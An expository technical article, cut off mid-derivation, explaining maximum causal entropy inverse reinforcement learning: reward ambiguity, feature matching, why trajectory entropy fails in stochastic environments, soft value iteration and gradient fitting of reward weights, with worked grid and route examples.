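# Inferring rewards and task specifications from demonstrations with maximum causal entropy models

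## Background: inferring a goal from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from records of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives each step a number, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody can write that function with confidence. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, which involves trading off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers but did not believe they could state the weights. Demonstrating how to drive is easier, and IRL works from such demonstrations. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications ranging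 from helicopter aerobatics, where an expert's recorded flights supplied preferences over 24 features, to predicting the routes of taxis.

Any method that infers a goal from demonstrations has to assume something about how goals produce behaviour. Maximum causal entropy (MCE) models assume an agent that acts randomly but favours actions that serve its goal. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called MCE the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The goal is usually a reward function, but it can also be a task specification, which is a set of acceptable trajectories. Each attempt then either satisfies the task or fails it.

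### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

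A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, whose return is its discounted total reward:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state, and its Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

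$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1, a computer can solve this equation by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. In IRL, a recorded trajectory is called a demonstration, and the person or machine that produced it is called the demonstrator.

A grid of six cells is enough to show all of this at work.

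| dry | dry | dry |
|---|---|---|
| **start** | **puddle** | **goal** |

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The floor is slippery, so 30% of the time a random move replaces the chosen one, a rule Abbeel and Ng used in a much larger grid. The agent therefore moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.775 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.075. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the trajectory, each step that ends in the puddle gives a reward of $-4$, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

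Solving the Bellman equation for this grid gives a Q-value of 5.9 for moving up from the start and 4.4 for moving right, so the optimal agent takes the four-move dry route over the two-move wet one. It completes that route without a slip only 36% of the time ($0.775^4$). It sometimes slips into the puddle it was avoiding, and an observer could mistake this for a preference unless the demonstrations record the agent's actions as well as the cells it visited.

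### Too many rewards fit

The inverse problem is to find a reward function that explains the demonstrations, given the rest of the MDP. It is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified this degeneracy as a key issue, since a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal.

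They also described that set exactly. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and write $a_1$ for whichever action the policy takes in each state. In the notation of The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

where $P_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$ and $R$ is the list of state rewards. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is just the list of state values under the policy. So the condition requires that, in every state, the policy's action lead on average to next states at least as valuable as any alternative would.

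Setting $R = 0$ satisfies this condition trivially, because every policy is then optimal and every demonstration is consistent with a demonstrator who has no preferences. The condition also holds for any positive multiple of a solution and for the sum of any two solutions. A positive multiple leaves preferences unchanged, so a demonstrator with rewards of 20 and −8 has the same preferences as one with 10 and −4. Other solutions represent different preferences. In the grid above, doubling the penalty for the puddle while leaving the goal at 10 makes the agent twice as averse to the puddle, but its optimal action is the same in every cell.

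One reward function can also have several optimal policies. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that all of them have the same values. If the puddle carries no penalty, the wet route is better, and if the penalty is 4, the dry route is better. At some penalty in between, the two routes tie, and any mixture of them is optimal.

Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin, and they penalized large rewards to keep the solution simple. This rules out the all-zero solution, but there is no particular reason to think that the demonstrator's real reward is the one with the widest margin.

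### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to copy a demonstrator's performance without settling which reward is the true one. They assumed that the reward is linear in known features of the state, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of measurements (is the car in the right lane, has it just hit something) and $w$ is an unknown list of weights. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of those measurements, averaged over trajectories:

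$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

Because expectation is linear, the expected return is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. In the small grid, two features are arriving at the goal and landing in the puddle, with weights 10 and $-4$. The optimal policy has feature expectations of about 0.661 and 0.170, so its expected return is $10 \times 0.661 - 4 \times 0.170 \approx 5.93$, which matches the value of the start state.

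Suppose now that a learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$. For any weights of length at most 1 (a limit that only fixes the scale),

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

The learner does as well as the demonstrator, to within $\varepsilon$, on the demonstrator's reward, without having to identify that reward.

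To find such a policy, the algorithm repeatedly looks for the weights on which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, then adds the optimal policy for those weights to its collection. It stops when the margin falls below $\varepsilon$, at which point a mixture of the collected policies comes close to $\mu_E$. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid with one feature for each of 64 square regions. The learner came near the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than methods that copied actions directly needed. Their worst-case guarantee is much looser. For that grid, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, it requires about ten million demonstrations to be 95% sure of coming within 1% of the largest possible return.

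Matching the demonstrator's features does not determine behaviour. In the large grid, two routes have the same features if they spend the same discounted time in each region, even if they move differently within it. Abbeel and Ng's mixtures can also match features while behaving differently, because they choose a policy at random at the start of the trajectory and then follow it throughout. For example, suppose a driver splits every journey evenly between two lanes. A policy that picks a lane at random before each journey and stays in it has, discounting aside, the same lane features on average. It therefore earns the same expected return under any reward built from those features, although an observer could tell the two apart after a single trip. Gleave and Toyer note that many reward weights likewise lead to policies with the demonstrator's feature counts. Among the matching policies, MCE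 models choose the one whose actions are most random, as measured by causal entropy.

### Why a demonstrator model

Averages also throw away information. A demonstration is a sequence of choices, and each choice is evidence about the goal, provided that one can say how probable it would be if the goal were such and such. The rule that supplies these probabilities is the demonstrator model. Given a candidate reward $R$, it yields a policy $\pi_R$, and the probability of a whole demonstration $\tau$ follows:

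$$P(\tau \mid R) = P(s_0) \prod_t \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

This is the likelihood when viewed as a function of $R$ with the demonstration held fixed. The starting state and the dynamics contribute the same factors for every goal, so only the action probabilities matter when an observer compares two goals.

Three models of the demonstrator's behaviour dominate the literature, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023). Under the optimality model, the demonstrator follows a policy with the highest possible expected return. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$, the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better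 actions. Under the maximum causal entropy (MCE) model, the demonstrator follows the policy that maximises expected reward plus a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its choices at each step.

The choice between them changes what an observer concludes. Suppose the demonstrator leaves the start cell of the small grid five times, moving up four times and right once. Under the optimality model, a demonstrator who gets a reward of −4 for the puddle would never move right, and one who doesn't mind the puddle would never move up, so both goals have a likelihood of zero. The only rewards with nonzero likelihood are those that make the two moves exactly equal, including the all-zero reward. A single lapse therefore rules out every sensible explanation.

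The Boltzmann-rational model with $\beta = 1$ gives these figures instead:

| Candidate goal | Probability of up | Probability of right | Likelihood of the five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 10, puddle −4 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.0035 |
| Goal 10, puddle 0 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.0001 |
| All rewards zero | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0010 |

The demonstrations now favor a reward that penalizes the puddle over one that ignores it by about 32 to 1. The all-zero reward no longer fits automatically, because it now predicts that all four directions are equally likely, and it loses by 3.6 to 1. Gleave and Toyer give this tolerance of mistakes as a main attraction of the MCE model too. Allowing for random mistakes gives every demonstration some probability, which matters because people often fall short of the best action in complex tasks.

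This tolerance requires someone to specify how much randomness to expect. In the same example, raising $\beta$ to 5 means assuming a much more reliable demonstrator. The same five choices then favor the all-zero reward by about 2.5 to 1, because the one move to the right would be so improbable for an agent that minds the puddle.

### Two purposes

How much this kind of error matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish two motives for IRL. One is imitation, where the designer wants a machine that performs the task and cares about the reward only as a means to that end. The other is to learn what the demonstrator wants.

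For imitation, a reward is useful because it carries over to situations that the demonstrations missed. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from example routes. If it only copies turns, it has no turn to copy at the first junction the demonstrator never visited, but if it has learned to prefer faster roads with fewer stop signs, it can plan a new route. The learned reward need not be the true one for this to work, so the usual measure compares policies instead of rewards. This measure, which Arora and Doshi describe as the inverse learning error, compares the value of the demonstrator's policy with the value of the learned policy, both under the true reward. In the small grid, a learner that wrongly sets the puddle's penalty at 8 still behaves perfectly, so its error is zero.

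That zero is not enough for someone who wants to know what the demonstrator wants. Suppose the dry detour takes ten moves instead of four, and that there are no slips, to keep the sums short. Wading is then worth 5 to an agent with a puddle penalty of 4, and 1 to an agent with a penalty of 8, while the detour is worth 3.9 to both. The demonstrator, whose penalty is 4, would wade, but a machine acting for it on the inferred penalty of 8 would take the detour. For this purpose the inferred goal has to be right, at least up to differences that could never affect a decision.

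Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows that a learned policy can copy a driver well even when its reward weights don't fully match the driver's stated priorities. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in a "nice" style, which meant avoiding collisions first, then preferring the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to going off the road. The learned policy spent 60% of its time in the right lane, as the driver had. Its weights ranked the lanes in the stated order, but they also penalised leaving the road on the left more than twelve times as heavily as leaving it on the right, which the stated priorities did not distinguish. The driver had gone off to the right about 7% of the time and never to the left. Abbeel and Ng thought the weights generally made intuitive sense, but said explicitly that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

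## Causal entropy and why ordinary entropy fails in a random world

Many behaviours can match a demonstrator's features, so MCE models need a rule for choosing among them. That rule comes from the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes put forward in 1957. It is for situations where someone knows a few facts about a probability distribution, such as an average, but not the distribution itself. Jaynes's advice was to consider every distribution that fits the facts and pick the one with the highest Shannon entropy:

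$$H(P) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so this choice adds as little as possible to the known facts.

Suppose a driver has three routes to work, with zero, one and two left turns, and an observer knows only that the driver averages half a left turn per trip. All three of these distributions fit (logarithms are natural throughout):

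| Distribution | No left turns | One | Two | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes, equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Never the middle route | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.90 |

The first two each rule out a route without evidence against it. In the third, each extra left turn multiplies a route's probability by 0.434, which is $e^{-0.83}$. Under mild conditions, the solution has this exponential form whenever the known facts are averages.

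Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the principle to whole trajectories. The known facts are now the demonstrator's feature expectations. If $\phi(\tau)$ lists the feature totals along a trajectory $\tau$, the maximum entropy distribution is

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot \phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}$$

where $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponent $w \cdot \phi(\tau)$ is the trajectory's return under a linear reward with weights $w$. So the observer in the example would read −0.83 as the driver's reward for a left turn. Trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and each extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable.

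### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested this model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh in 12 weeks. They represented the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. They described each route with 22 features, which counted the miles on each type of road and the turns of each type. They split the records into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The model used the same weights for every trip, even though destinations differed.

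One rival model was the Boltzmann-rational model, which assigns probabilities one action at a time. It differs from the maximum entropy model even when all routes are equally good. Suppose the first junction offers two roads, and one of them later forks into two routes. The Boltzmann-rational model splits the probability evenly at each junction, so the route that never forks gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. The maximum entropy model gives each route 1/3.

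The models had to predict a driver's route from its origin and destination:

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% right | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Boltzmann-rational, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest route under its weights | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
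| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The improvements were statistically significant, though the lead over the Boltzmann-rational model in shared distance was only about one percentage point. The gap in log probability is more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum entropy model made a typical recorded route almost three times as probable as the Boltzmann-rational model did. A companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, also used taxi records to predict a driver's next turn and guess the destination from the first part of a trip.

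The road network in the taxi study was deterministic. A driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left, so choosing actions amounts to choosing a trajectory.

### The risky path

In a random environment, an agent chooses its actions but not what follows from them. Ziebart and colleagues handled this by multiplying in the dynamics:

$$P(\tau \mid w) \approx \frac{e^{w \cdot \phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)} \prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

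They offered this as an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues still treats stochastic environments this way.

A small example from Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, which Gleave and Toyer later simplified, shows how badly the formula can go wrong. An agent can take a safe route to a goal, through a middle state, for a certain return of 1. It can also try a shortcut, which reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a pit with a return of −100. Ignoring discounting, the formula gives:

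| Trajectory | Chance, once the agent has chosen | Return | Weight | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | 1 | $e$ | 2/3 |
| Shortcut, reaches the goal | 1/2 | 1 | $e/2$ | 1/3 |
| Shortcut, ends in the pit | 1/2 | −100 | $e^{-100}/2$ | below $10^{-44}$ |

So the 2008 model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut a third of the time. An agent that did so would get an average return of about −16.

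The MCE model compares expected returns instead. The safe route is worth 1 and the shortcut is worth $\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(-100) = -49.5$, so the probability of the shortcut is

$$\frac{e^{-49.5}}{e^{1} + e^{-49.5}} \approx 10^{-22}$$

The 2008 model is so optimistic because it treats luck as something the agent can choose. In the table, the shortcut almost never fails, although its real chance of failing is one half. A trajectory's weight is $e$ to the power of its return plus the logarithms of its transition probabilities, so a lucky coin toss lowers the exponent by only $\log 2$, the same as losing about 0.69 units of return. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) describes this as an agent "paying" a penalty to ignore the real randomness.

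If the reward is large enough, the model can assign a high probability to almost any unlikely outcome. Suppose that the shortcut succeeds only one time in a hundred, with a return of 6. Its success has a weight of $0.01 \times e^6 \approx 4.0$ against 2.7 for the safe route, so the model gives it a probability of 60%. Gleave and Toyer point out that no real policy can make a trajectory more likely than its transitions allow, which here is 1%.

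This also spoils the inference of rewards. Suppose that a demonstrator always takes the safe route in the original example, and that an observer fits one reward for the goal and one for the pit. Making the pit worse never brings the predicted probability of the shortcut below 1/3, because the shortcut trajectory that reaches the goal keeps its weight. As the penalty grows, the model's feature expectations converge to those of the demonstrator, who always reaches the goal and never falls into the pit. But a machine that ran the fitted policy would fall into the pit on one trip in six. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that matching features means matching performance doesn't apply, because the features match only in a distribution that no policy can produce.

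Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) tested the risky path in *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks. They trained each algorithm with 15 random seeds and gave the IRL methods demonstrations from an optimal policy. Maximum entropy IRL earned a low return, while maximum causal entropy IRL did well. Algorithms that compared single state-action pairs rather than whole trajectories also avoided the problem. According to *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024), many later methods that build on the 2008 framework still become risk-seeking in random environments.

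### Three kinds of entropy

The repair is to measure only the randomness that belongs to the agent. Write $S$ for the sequence of states and $A$ for the sequence of actions, and let $S_{0:t}$ mean the states up to time $t$. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

$$\text{Shannon entropy of the trajectory:}\quad H(S, A) = \mathbb{E}[-\log P(S, A)]$$

$$\text{Conditional entropy:}\quad H(A \mid S) = \sum_t H(A_t \mid S_{0:T}, A_{0:t-1})$$

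$$\text{Causal entropy:}\quad H(A \,\|\, S) = \sum_t H(A_t \mid S_{0:t}, A_{0:t-1})$$

Conditional entropy and causal entropy differ in a single index. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain each action is given all the states, including later ones, while causal entropy uses only the states up to the moment of choice. For a policy that depends only on the current state, causal entropy is the sum of the terms $H(A_t \mid S_t)$, each multiplied by $\gamma^t$ if there is discounting.

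If an agent in the original risky path tosses a fair coin to choose its route, its causal entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the uncertainty of the toss. Its conditional entropy is zero, because anyone who sees the whole list of states can tell which route it took. The Shannon entropy of its trajectory is 1.04, because the outcome of the shortcut adds uncertainty.

The difference between 1.04 and 0.69 is not a coincidence. The chain rule for entropy splits the uncertainty of a trajectory into two parts:

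$$H(S, A) = \underbrace{\sum_t H(S_t \mid S_{t-1}, A_{t-1})}_{\text{transition entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_t H(A_t \mid S_t)}_{\text{causal entropy}}$$

The first term of the first sum is the uncertainty of the starting state. In the example, the agent tries the shortcut half the time, and each try adds $\log 2$, so the transition entropy is 0.35. An agent that maximised total entropy would favour actions because their results are uncertain. With no rewards, it would take the shortcut two thirds of the time, because the shortcut has two possible outcomes and the safe route has one. An agent that maximised causal entropy would take each route half the time.

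When the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic, the transition entropy is zero and the two methods agree. Gleave and Toyer also prove this using trajectory probabilities. In the MCE model, an action's probability is $e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$, where $Q$ and $V$ are softened versions of the usual values, which the next section derives. With no randomness or discounting, $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward plus $V(s_{t+1})$. Multiplying the action probabilities along a trajectory cancels every $V$ except the first and leaves $e^{\text{return}} / e^{V(s_0)}$, the 2008 formula. In a random world, $Q$ contains the average of $V$ over all possible next states, while the trajectory contains only the one that occurred, so the $V$ terms don't cancel.

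The double bar comes from the theory of directed information, which James Massey introduced to study communication channels with feedback. Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2009), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, define the directed information from one sequence to another as the amount by which causal access to the first reduces uncertainty about the second:

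$$I(S \to A) = H(A) - H(A \,\|\, S)$$

They illustrate directed information with a gambler who bets on a series of horse races and receives a tip before each one. At fair odds, the tips increase the growth rate of the gambler's wealth by exactly the directed information per race. If the gambler could read all the future tips in advance, the gain would be the ordinary mutual information instead. For the agent that tosses a coin, the mutual information between states and actions is 0.69, but the directed information from states to actions is zero because the states reveal the choice only after the agent has made it.

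Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the 2008 formula. They call its original derivation heuristic but show that the formula exactly solves a different problem. Let $q(\tau)$ be the product of the starting and transition probabilities, with no factor for the actions. Among all trajectory distributions $p$ that match the demonstrator's features, the formula gives the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$, $\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(\tau) - \log q(\tau)]$. They also found that the published algorithms compute the necessary sums only approximately, and that an exact algorithm learned rewards better.

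Their result shows exactly how the two models differ. If $p$ comes from a policy, then $p(\tau)/q(\tau)$ is the product of the action probabilities, and the divergence is minus the causal entropy. Both models minimise this divergence, but the MCE model searches only among distributions that some policy can produce. The 2008 model searches among all distributions, including one in which a fair coin always lands in the agent's favour. The 2008 model is mathematically consistent, but it is a poor description of an agent that can't control the coin.

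Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2010 in a pursuit game with three agents on a four-by-four grid. Each agent's moves succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, and each agent gained or lost depending on which others shared its cell. The models learned from five trajectories of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth. Over six versions of the game, the causal model consistently predicted better than one that used the older method of summing over future states. The test was not circular, because the simulated agents mixed optimal policies for different time horizons and did not follow the MCE model.

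### The worst-case theorem

In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) note that justifications for Jaynes's principle, that an observer should maximise entropy, have often been unclear or disputed, and they offer one based on a game. A forecaster announces a probability for every outcome and incurs a log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability announced for the outcome that occurs. An opponent chooses the true distribution from all those that fit the known averages. The maximum entropy distribution is the forecast with the lowest worst-case expected loss.

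The example of the driver with three routes shows how the proof works. Under the maximum entropy forecast, the loss is 0.48 plus 0.83 for each left turn. The expected loss is therefore $0.48 + 0.83 \times 0.5 \approx 0.90$ for every driver who averages half a left turn, however that driver divides the trips among the routes. Any other forecast has an expected loss above 0.90 if the driver follows the maximum entropy distribution, because expected log loss is lowest when the forecaster announces the true probabilities. So every other forecast has a higher worst-case expected loss. For example, a forecaster who announced the first distribution in the table would incur an infinite loss the first time the driver made two left turns.

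Ziebart and colleagues extended the theorem to forecasters that predict actions one at a time from past events only. The optimal forecast is then the MCE policy. The first step of the proof carries over because the loss on each action is $V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a_t)$. If the next states follow the assumed dynamics, the values of later states cancel on average. With no discounting, the expected total loss is $\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)] - w \cdot \mu_E$, which is the same for every demonstrator with feature expectations $\mu_E$.

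The theorem needs known dynamics for this cancellation. If the observer has the dynamics wrong, the cancellation fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describe the method as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one.

The theorem also requires the exact feature expectations, but an observer with a few demonstrations can only estimate them. If the driver's true average is 0.7 left turns instead of 0.5, the same forecast has an expected loss of 1.07 instead of 0.90. The usual remedy is to match the features only approximately, which amounts to penalizing large weights.

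The choice of log loss also matters. Log loss suits someone who cares about the probability of each action and wants to avoid ruling out anything that later happens. Someone who only wants to name the most likely route, or to avoid a collision, needs a different loss. Grünwald and Dawid show that each loss function has its own version of entropy to maximise, so the exponential form is not the safest choice for every purpose. They also warn that worst-case reasoning has problems, and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

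The theorem therefore gives an observer who knows only the dynamics and the average features a good reason to predict actions with the MCE policy. It does not establish how demonstrators choose their actions, because the opponent in the game may pick any behaviour that fits the averages.

It also doesn't show that the weights are the demonstrator's reward. A driver who follows the second row of the table produces the same average and therefore the same weight of −0.83 per left turn. But that driver makes two left turns on a quarter of trips and never makes just one, which a steady dislike of left turns can't explain.

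Attitudes to risk can cause similar problems. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with simulated demonstrators trained to avoid bad outcomes, even if this somewhat lowered their average return. A maximum entropy method that assumed they cared only about the average did worse than one that modelled the whole distribution of returns.

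## The maximum causal entropy model and how a reward is fitted to it

The rule for choosing among matching policies can be written as an optimisation problem that contains no reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(\pi) = \mu_E$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the discounted causal entropy, and the features $\phi(s,a)$ may now depend on the action as well as the state. Ziebart and colleagues solved this problem in 2010 with Lagrange multipliers, and Gleave and Toyer give a shorter derivation. Both derivations start with trajectories of a fixed length of $N$ steps, numbered 0 to $N-1$, and let the policy change from step to step.

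To handle the constraint, give each feature a multiplier, collect the multipliers in a list $w$, and add the mismatch in features to the objective:

$$\Lambda(\pi, w) = H(\pi) + w \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\big)$$

For any policy that matches the demonstrator's features, the second term is zero and $\Lambda$ is just the entropy. The maximum of $\Lambda$ over all policies, $g(w)$, is therefore at least the highest entropy of any matching policy. Every $w$ gives an upper bound on that entropy, and the dual problem is to find the $w$ that gives the lowest bound.

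With $w$ fixed, $\mu_E$ contributes only a constant, so the policy that maximises $\Lambda$ also maximises $H(\pi) + w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. The second term is the expected return under the reward $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The multipliers are therefore reward weights, and the policy maximises expected return plus causal entropy.

### Soft value iteration

It is easiest to find this policy by working backwards from the end of the trajectory. At the last step, in state $s$, the agent picks action probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximise its expected reward plus the entropy of the choice. Write $r(a)$ for $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$ and $Z$ for $\sum_a e^{r(a)}$. Then

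$$\sum_a \pi(a)\big[r(a) - \log \pi(a)\big] = \log Z - \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{e^{r(a)}/Z}$$

The last sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi(a) = e^{r(a)}/Z$. So this policy is the best one, and $\log Z$ is the most the agent can get.

One step earlier the same argument applies, except that each action's reward must also include the discounted value of what follows. Repeating it back to the start gives soft value iteration:

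$$Q_t(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

$$V_t(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_t(a \mid s) = e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$$

with $V_N = 0$. These are the Bellman equations with a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. The log-sum-exp is always a little above the maximum, and the gap is larger when the alternatives are close. Two actions worth 5 and 3 give a soft value of 5.13, while two actions worth 5 each give 5.69, because the agent can randomise between them at no cost. If all the rewards grow in proportion, the differences between actions come to outweigh the entropy and the policy approaches an optimal one.

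The exponent contains the soft Q-value. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games*, point out that several later papers put the immediate reward there instead, which is the 2008 formula and is wrong when the dynamics are random.

The three routes from the previous section, where one of two roads later forks, give a small example of the recursion. If all the routes have zero reward, the fork has a soft value of $\log 2$, because two equally good options remain. At the first junction, the forking road is worth $\log 2$ and the other road 0, so the roads have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and each of the three routes has probability 1/3.

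That answer is not sensible if the fork is only a choice between two sides of the same short block, since most drivers would regard the two routes as one. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the probabilities should then approach 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which the MCE model cannot produce while the three rewards are equal. Their model gives the entropy in each state its own multiplier, which the algorithm learns from features such as how much the routes overlap. A multiplier of $k < 1$ at the fork lowers its soft value from $\log 2$ to $k \log 2$, and as $k$ approaches zero, the choice at the first junction approaches an even split. They report that this model recovered rewards and trajectories better than the standard one on taxi data and in a grid world, but it has a second set of parameters to fit to the same demonstrations.

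### Fitting the weights

The remaining task is to find the $w$ that minimises $g(w)$. Its gradient is simple. At the best policy for a given $w$, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on $\Lambda$, so only the direct effect of $w$ counts:

$$\nabla g(w) = \mu(\pi_w) - \mu_E$$

Moving against this gradient increases the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the model predicts. The full algorithm starts from any $w$ and repeats three steps:

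1. Run soft value iteration backwards from the last step to get the policy $\pi_w$.
2. Starting from the distribution over initial states, push the probabilities forwards through the policy and the dynamics to find how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. Add up the features to get $\mu(\pi_w)$.
3. Replace $w$ with $w + \alpha\,(\mu_E - \mu(\pi_w))$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.

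The smallest possible example has one state, one step and two actions. The single feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and 80% of the demonstrations choose the first. With $w = 0$ the model predicts an even split, so the first gradient step is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. With a step size of 1, the algorithm continues like this:

| Weight $w$ | Predicted share of first action | Demonstrated minus predicted |
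|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 0.300 | 0.574 | 0.226 |
| 0.526 | 0.628 | 0.172 |
| … | … | … |
| 1.386 | 0.800 | 0 |

It stops where $e^w/(e^w + 1) = 0.8$, so $w = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$. The weight is the logarithm of the demonstrator's odds of choosing the first action.

If every demonstration chooses the first action, no finite weight fits, because the model always gives the second action some probability. The algorithm then keeps increasing $w$ without limit, more and more slowly. Ziebart and colleagues assume for simplicity that every action has some probability, and suggest matching the features only to within a small tolerance when that assumption fails. With a tolerance of 0.05, the predicted probability of the first action becomes 0.95 and the weight becomes $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. This weight depends on the tolerance as well as on the demonstrator, so it is a poor measure of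 how strongly the demonstrator prefers the first action.

The backward and forward passes avoid listing trajectories. With 10 actions and 20 steps there are $10^{20}$ possible action sequences, but each pass handles every transition only 20 times. Both passes must run again whenever $w$ changes, though. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes the procedure as dual ascent in which each step requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification And A Few Regressions* (Van Der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) lists repeated dynamic programming among the complications of practical IRL.

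### The same fit from maximum likelihood

There is another way to arrive at this algorithm, which doesn't mention feature matching. Assume that the demonstrator follows the policy $\pi_w$ for some unknown $w$, and choose the $w$ that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. Leaving out the dynamics, which do not depend on $w$, the expected log likelihood is

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(Q_t(s_t,a_t) - V_t(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

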